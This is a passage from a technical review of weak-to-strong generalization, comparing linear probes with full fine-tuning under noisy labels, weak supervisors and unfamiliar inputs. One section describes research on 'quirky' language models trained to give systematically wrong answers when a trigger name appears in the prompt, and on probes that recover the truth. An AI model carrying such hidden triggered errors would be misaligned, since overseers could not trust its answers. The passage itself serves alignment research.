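A probe can still do better if its features cannot represent the supervisor's mistakes, as in the earlier example where the supervisor reversed the label of every long answer. That supervisor's ε was 25%, which gives a lower bound of 12.5% on the worst-case error, but the probe made no errors.

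People's mistakes on CIFAR-10 seem to leave far fewer inputs without signal. At the published error rates, at least one of three labellers would be wrong on about 44% of images if their mistakes were independent, and on about 18% if they all made the same mistakes. The actual figure is 40%, which suggests that most errors were individual slips. Zhu and colleagues estimate that at most 4% of CIFAR-10N inputs have no signal under the "Worst" labels, although 40% of those labels are wrong.

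The estimate comes from training one probe on correct labels and another on the "Worst" labels, then using their predictions in place of the true probabilities. An input counts as having no signal if the two probes give different answers. The probes' accuracies were 99.3% and 95.7%, so they had to disagree on at least 3.5% of images. The method therefore measures how often human errors mislead a probe, and it would miss any consistent error that the features cannot express.

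Datasets labelled by a weak model are likely to contain many more no-signal inputs than CIFAR-N, especially among hard questions, where the model may be consistently wrong. The CIFAR-N results may therefore overstate how well probes learn from weak models. Much of the probe's advantage on CIFAR-N comes from averaging out isolated labelling errors that LP-FT probably memorised, and a weak model makes few such errors.

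*Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (Li and Zhang, 2021) provides some evidence from labels that a network produced. Li and Zhang fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene, using either labels with random flips or another network's predictions, 25% of which were wrong. One variant of fine-tuning limited how far each layer's weights could move from their pretrained values. Their own method sets tighter limits for early layers than for late ones. It also replaces labels that conflict with the network's confident predictions, and gives less weight to examples with a high loss.

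| Training labels | Ordinary fine-tuning | With a limit on weight changes | Li and Zhang's full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random flips | 65.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| 40% random flips | 57.5% | 62.7% | 68.1% |
| 25% wrong, from a network | 67.5% | 68.9% | 70.1% |

Limiting weight changes added 4 to 5 points when labels were flipped at random, but only 1.4 with the network's labels. This may be partly because the network's mistakes did less harm to begin with, perhaps by falling on images the student would have misclassified anyway. Li and Zhang did not train a probe, but their result suggests that restricting a student helps less when the labelling mistakes come from another model than when they are random.

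### Cleaning the labels before fine-tuning

The crossover on CIFAR-N suggests removing wrong labels before fine-tuning, and Ahn and colleagues found that this can work well. They also plotted the features of several networks before and after full fine-tuning. With 90% of labels flipped, fine-tuning mixed the categories together, but with 10% flipped it separated them more clearly than before. The 10% result is consistent with Burns and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on weak labels made correct answers easier for a linear classifier to extract.

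Their method, TURN, has three steps:

1. Train a probe on all the labels. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the predicted probability of the training label and q is a setting. Compared with cross-entropy, this reduces the influence of labels that the probe considers unlikely.
2. Compute the loss on every example and divide each category's examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group. Keep the same number of low-loss examples from each category.
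3. Fine-tune all the weights on these examples, repeating the selection before each pass as the model improves.

On the ViT network, TURN reached 90.5% accuracy with 60% random flips, compared with a best score of 88.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 40% image-dependent errors, TURN reached 87.8% and ordinary fine-tuning at best 64.8%. With 90% random flips, TURN reached 84.5%, but most of the improvement came from the first step, where changing the loss alone raised the probe's best accuracy from 64.6% to 80.9%. On a network whose original features separated the categories poorly, TURN reached only 28.5% with 90% flips.

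Methods that select labels can also compete with probes on human errors. On the "Worst" set, the full-size DINOv2 probe scored 95.7%, slightly below the 96.3% of ProMix, a 2023 method designed to make the most of clean examples. On CIFAR-100N, the probe scored 83.2% and ProMix scored 73.8%.

The selection step is the part of TURN least certain to work on weak labels. It treats a label as correct if the probe can predict it, so it will keep any supervisor mistake that the probe can predict from the features. EleutherAI's similar filter did not consistently help language models, perhaps for this reason.

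### Flipped labels in language models

Language models also tolerate moderate label noise, but their results become erratic near the 50% limit for yes-or-no tasks. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, flipping 20% of the labels in a sentiment task, targeting influential training examples, lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 91.3% to 90.7%. Flipping 40% in the same way lowered it to 75.5%, while flipping 40% at random lowered it to 82.3%.

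LoRA gave no protection here, reaching 73.9% compared with 75.5% for full fine-tuning. But a small difference is weak evidence at this noise level, because three further runs of Llama-2 7B with LoRA and 40% flipped labels scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, although they differed only in their random seeds.

The wrong labels mostly changed the later layers, which carry most of the information about the task, and left the earliest ones nearly intact. Freezing only the early layers would therefore protect features that would have changed little anyway. The paper includes no probes trained as students, so it can't show whether freezing the whole model would have helped. It also cites a 2022 finding that BERT, a language model from 2018, withstood artificial label noise but did substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the text.

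## When the student is tested on inputs unlike its training data

Most of the experiments so far tested students on inputs like their training data. On unfamiliar inputs, the theory of feature distortion predicts that a linear probe will do better than full fine-tuning. With correct labels it usually does, at least on images. No study appears to have made the same comparison with labels from a weak model.

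### Ten image benchmarks with correct labels

Kumar and colleagues trained image models on one dataset and tested them on another that had the same categories but different-looking images. They did this for ten pairs of datasets, using networks with several kinds of pretraining. They chose the training settings only by accuracy on familiar images.

| Method | Average accuracy, familiar images | Average accuracy, unfamiliar images |
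|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning gained about 2 points on familiar images and lost about 7 on unfamiliar ones. The loss varied a great deal between pairs.

| Training images | Unfamiliar test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 24.2 |
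| ImageNet | ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 52.4% | 70.6% | 18.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 27.8% | 45.7% | 17.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% | 5.9 |
| Satellite images of North America | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 4.6 |
| Living-17 (17 groups of animals) | Other species in the same groups | 77.8% | 82.2% | 4.4 |
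| CIFAR-10 | STL (another photograph collection) | 82.4% | 85.1% | 2.7 |
| Entity-30 (30 broad categories) | Other members of the same categories | 60.7% | 63.2% | 2.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 (a close replica) | 71.5% | 69.7% | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (a close replica) | 92.3% | 82.7% | −9.6 |

The first three pairs account for most of the average difference, and the median lead is only 4.5 points. DomainNet is unusual because the probe also did better on familiar sketches, by 89.4% to 84.5%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that its training set of about 20,000 images may be too small for fine-tuning. Some of the 24-point lead may therefore have causes other than unfamiliar inputs.

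LP-FT had the best average on both familiar and unfamiliar images. On STL it reached 90.7%, well above both the probe and ordinary fine-tuning, so some change to the features was useful. The probe scored slightly higher than LP-FT on Entity-30, but the difference was within the margin of error. On familiar satellite images, LP-FT scored 51.8% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 56.5%.

Across the datasets, LP-FT changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. This fits the theory's explanation of why LP-FT succeeds, but a student whose features change little can still copy wrong labels.

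### Small shifts and poorer features

Fine-tuning won only on the two pairs whose test images closely replicate the training images. Standard weak-to-strong experiments resemble these pairs.

Fine-tuning also beat probing when the pretrained features were worse. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues replaced the pretrained network with an earlier one that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. Fine-tuning then scored 71% on the unfamiliar species and the probe scored 66%. With the better network, the probe had scored 4 points higher than fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues' probes on language models had a low maximum accuracy, so a probe might have no advantage on unfamiliar text either.

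Fine-tuning still did worse than probing when it was stopped earlier. When Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the unfamiliar images, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and probing averaged 67.1%. This favored fine-tuning, since a real trainer could not choose settings this way.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether a model's features are good enough. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers, which differed only in their random seeds, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned all the weights on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. The four cities in a training example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two regions.

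The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Accuracy on familiar combinations predicted these results poorly. The median model scored 89% on familiar combinations, and many models with similar scores failed on the mixed examples.

Limiting how much the features could change made accuracy on familiar inputs a better predictor of accuracy on the mixed examples, raising the correlation from 0.51 to 0.67. Yang and Park did this by penalizing changes to the activations at the fifth of six layers. Models with poor features could then no longer fit the training task well, and accuracy on familiar inputs ranged from 10% to 86%. However, too strong a penalty made the good models generalize worse.

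So when the labels are correct, a student that cannot learn a task without large changes to its features is likely to do badly on unfamiliar inputs. With weak labels, this difficulty would be harder to interpret, because the student might be failing to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Yang and Park used correct labels throughout and did not train probes as students. Most of their evidence is synthetic, but a similar penalty also helped the language model Pythia-160M answer questions that required combining two facts, raising its accuracy from 22.2% to between 24.4% and 29.1%, depending on the layer.

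### Correct labels for easy cases only

People who supervise a more capable model may be able to label easy cases correctly but barely able to label hard ones. If they label only the easy cases, the student trains on correct labels but later has to answer harder, unfamiliar questions. The theory of feature distortion fits this situation better than it fits the standard weak-to-strong experiment.

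In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles. They fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on puzzles up to a chosen difficulty rating, then tested them on puzzles of every difficulty and separately on those rated 2000 or higher. Training on easy puzzles, even only those rated 800 or lower, improved average accuracy across the full test set. On the hardest puzzles, the fine-tuned models did no better than they had before fine-tuning.

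Feature distortion could explain this, but it is also possible that training on easy puzzles teaches nothing useful for hard ones. The untuned models were also a strong baseline, because their pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. Burns and colleagues did not train probes on the puzzles, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Results on school and university questions were more encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, in three ways:

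- They trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the middle and last layers, joined into one list of 16,384 numbers. The probe scored each possible answer and chose the highest.
- They fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights at reduced precision.
- They put up to ten solved examples into the prompt and changed no weights.

The probe and QLoRA each trained on only 160 questions. Depending on the dataset, "easy" meant science questions for grades 3 to 5, high-school questions, or problems with few reasoning steps. The corresponding hard questions were for grade 8, for college, or had many steps. Hase and colleagues measured success by the supervision gap recovered:

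(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The gap is the difference in accuracy on hard questions between training on hard questions and no training. With examples in the prompt, easy questions recovered 96% of this gap on grade-school science, 97% on high-school versus college questions, 72% on general-knowledge questions that combine several facts, and 79% on mathematics word problems. Only the grade-school science estimate is precise. The 95% interval for the college questions, for instance, extends 59 percentage points either side.

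QLoRA also recovered between 70% and 100% on the three datasets other than mathematics. Hase and colleagues describe the overall result as robust across all three methods, but single out prompting and QLoRA as the most effective. They show the probe's recovery only in a chart, and the accuracies they print for it come from training and testing on questions of mixed difficulty.

| Dataset | Untrained | Linear probe | QLoRA | Examples in the prompt |
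|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school science (ARC) | 85.9% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 91.8% |
| High-school and college science (MMLU) | 48.3% | 53.0% | 52.8% | 56.8% |
| Combining facts (StrategyQA) | 62.4% | 68.8% | 66.4% | 70.0% |

The probe matched QLoRA or beat it slightly, whereas Burns and colleagues' probes fell well short of full fine-tuning. The small training set may explain the difference, since QLoRA made only about 12 weight updates. Reading a middle layer as well as the last may also have helped the probe. QLoRA did better when the model could write out its reasoning, reaching 75.1% on StrategyQA. A probe that only scores finished answers cannot use this method.

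The benefit of easy labels shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. For college questions, grade 8 examples recovered 74% of the gap and grade 3 examples recovered 57%.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found mixed results from fine-tuning on easy mathematics, in a comparison that did not include a probe. Llemma-7B, a language model for mathematics, did best on the whole test set when trained on problems of every difficulty. On the hard problems alone, it did better when trained only on easy problems or only on hard ones than when trained on all of them.

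### Probes that outlast a model's wrong answers

A stricter test changes both the difficulty of the questions and the reliability of the model's own answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used LoRA to train models that answer correctly when a prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. In arithmetic, for example, with Bob in the prompt, the model calls a sum correct only if its first digit is one too high. They trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 datasets.

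They trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with correct labels and Alice in the prompt. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt, where the model's own answers follow Bob's errors. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one.

A probe trained on Bob's labels averaged 0.53 on these hard questions, while one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87 on hard questions in the same kind of prompt. The best method, which read the activations twice, once with each possible answer added to the prompt, recovered 75% of this gap, for a score of about 0.79. Ordinary logistic regression recovered 68%. When the training and test questions were equally difficult, the best method recovered 89%, so most of what the probes learned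 from easy questions carried over. Less carried over on SciQ, the science dataset in several weak-to-strong experiments, where only 40% of the gap was recovered.

Probes on middle layers gave more predictable results than probes on late ones, so the final activations that Burns and colleagues used may be a poor choice for unfamiliar inputs. The results may overstate how well probes would work on an ordinary pretrained model, because Mallen and colleagues had already trained their models to answer correctly in Alice's prompts, which probably made the truth easier for a probe to find. They also did not fine-tune a student on the easy questions, so the experiment shows that probes can generalize this way but not that they do so better than fine-tuning.

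### Wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, then tested them in Alice's prompts on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. The probes' predictions did not track the model's output, which was correct in Alice's prompts. This suggests that the probes repeated Bob's systematic errors there, much as the probe in the two-axis example extended a wrong label to the second axis.

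If wrong labels are more common on hard questions, it may be better to train only on easier ones. Hase and colleagues tested this with probes on the high-school and college questions, making the college labels wrong twice as often as the high-school labels. When at least 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong, training on high-school questions gave better accuracy on college questions than training on college questions did. The errors were simulated, so the result may not apply to mistakes that follow a pattern.

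Burns and colleagues tried something similar with a real weak supervisor and fine-tuned students. They trained the students only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about, and tested them on the usual mixture. This filtering helped when only about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were correct, perhaps because it discarded too many hard questions, as strict filtering did for Shi and colleagues.

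The inputs a supervisor labels can also differ from its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained AlexNet supervisors on images from one source and had them label images from another. The students, which were linear probes on a frozen DINO network, were trained and tested on the second source, so the shift between sources affected only the supervisor.

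| Dataset | What changed for the supervisor | Supervisor | Probe on weak labels | Probe on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 61% |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | Camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 2% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Time period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −1% |

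Average PGR on the three changed datasets was 1.8%. In another test, with 19 kinds of image corruption such as blur and added noise, the student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11.

The results on hospital images count especially strongly against the hypothesis that freezing the features protects a student. A linear classifier on these features can reach 97.9% accuracy, so missing information did not cause the low accuracy with weak labels. The features must also have let the probe fit many of the supervisor's mistakes. A fully fine-tuned student might have copied even more of them, but Jeon and colleagues did not train one for this comparison.

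RAVEN improved the probes by using several supervisors, trained in the same way from different random seeds. These supervisors were about equally accurate on familiar images but differed much more on unfamiliar ones. The student first trains on the examples that all the supervisors label alike, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. With three supervisors, RAVEN recovered an average of 16.1% of the performance gap (PGR), compared with 10.4% for a plain average of their labels.

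PGR fell less on text. When language models classified Amazon reviews, a Llama student with 8 billion weights had a PGR of 11% for unfamiliar reviewers, compared with 31% for familiar ones. A Qwen student with 7 billion weights had a PGR of 30% for unfamiliar reviewers and 53% for familiar ones. The students had more training examples in the unfamiliar condition, so these comparisons may understate the harm from unfamiliar inputs.

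### Combinations that remain untested

As of December 2026, no study appears to have trained both a probe and a fully fine-tuned student on a weak model's labels, then tested both on inputs unlike their training data. It is also unclear from theory which would do better, since fine-tuning can distort features and a probe can spread the errors it has learned.

Two easier comparisons of probing and full fine-tuning also seem to be missing. Hase and colleagues compared probes with QLoRA on language models trained with correct labels on easy questions, but did not test full fine-tuning. Jeon and colleagues used supervisors that label unfamiliar images, and trained probes but no fully fine-tuned students.

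The main comparison could use existing datasets. For example, a small network could label the DomainNet sketches, and both kinds of student could train on those labels. Measuring the students' accuracy on photographs and paintings, and how often they repeat the small network's mistakes there, would show whether the probe keeps its 24-point lead when the labels are wrong.
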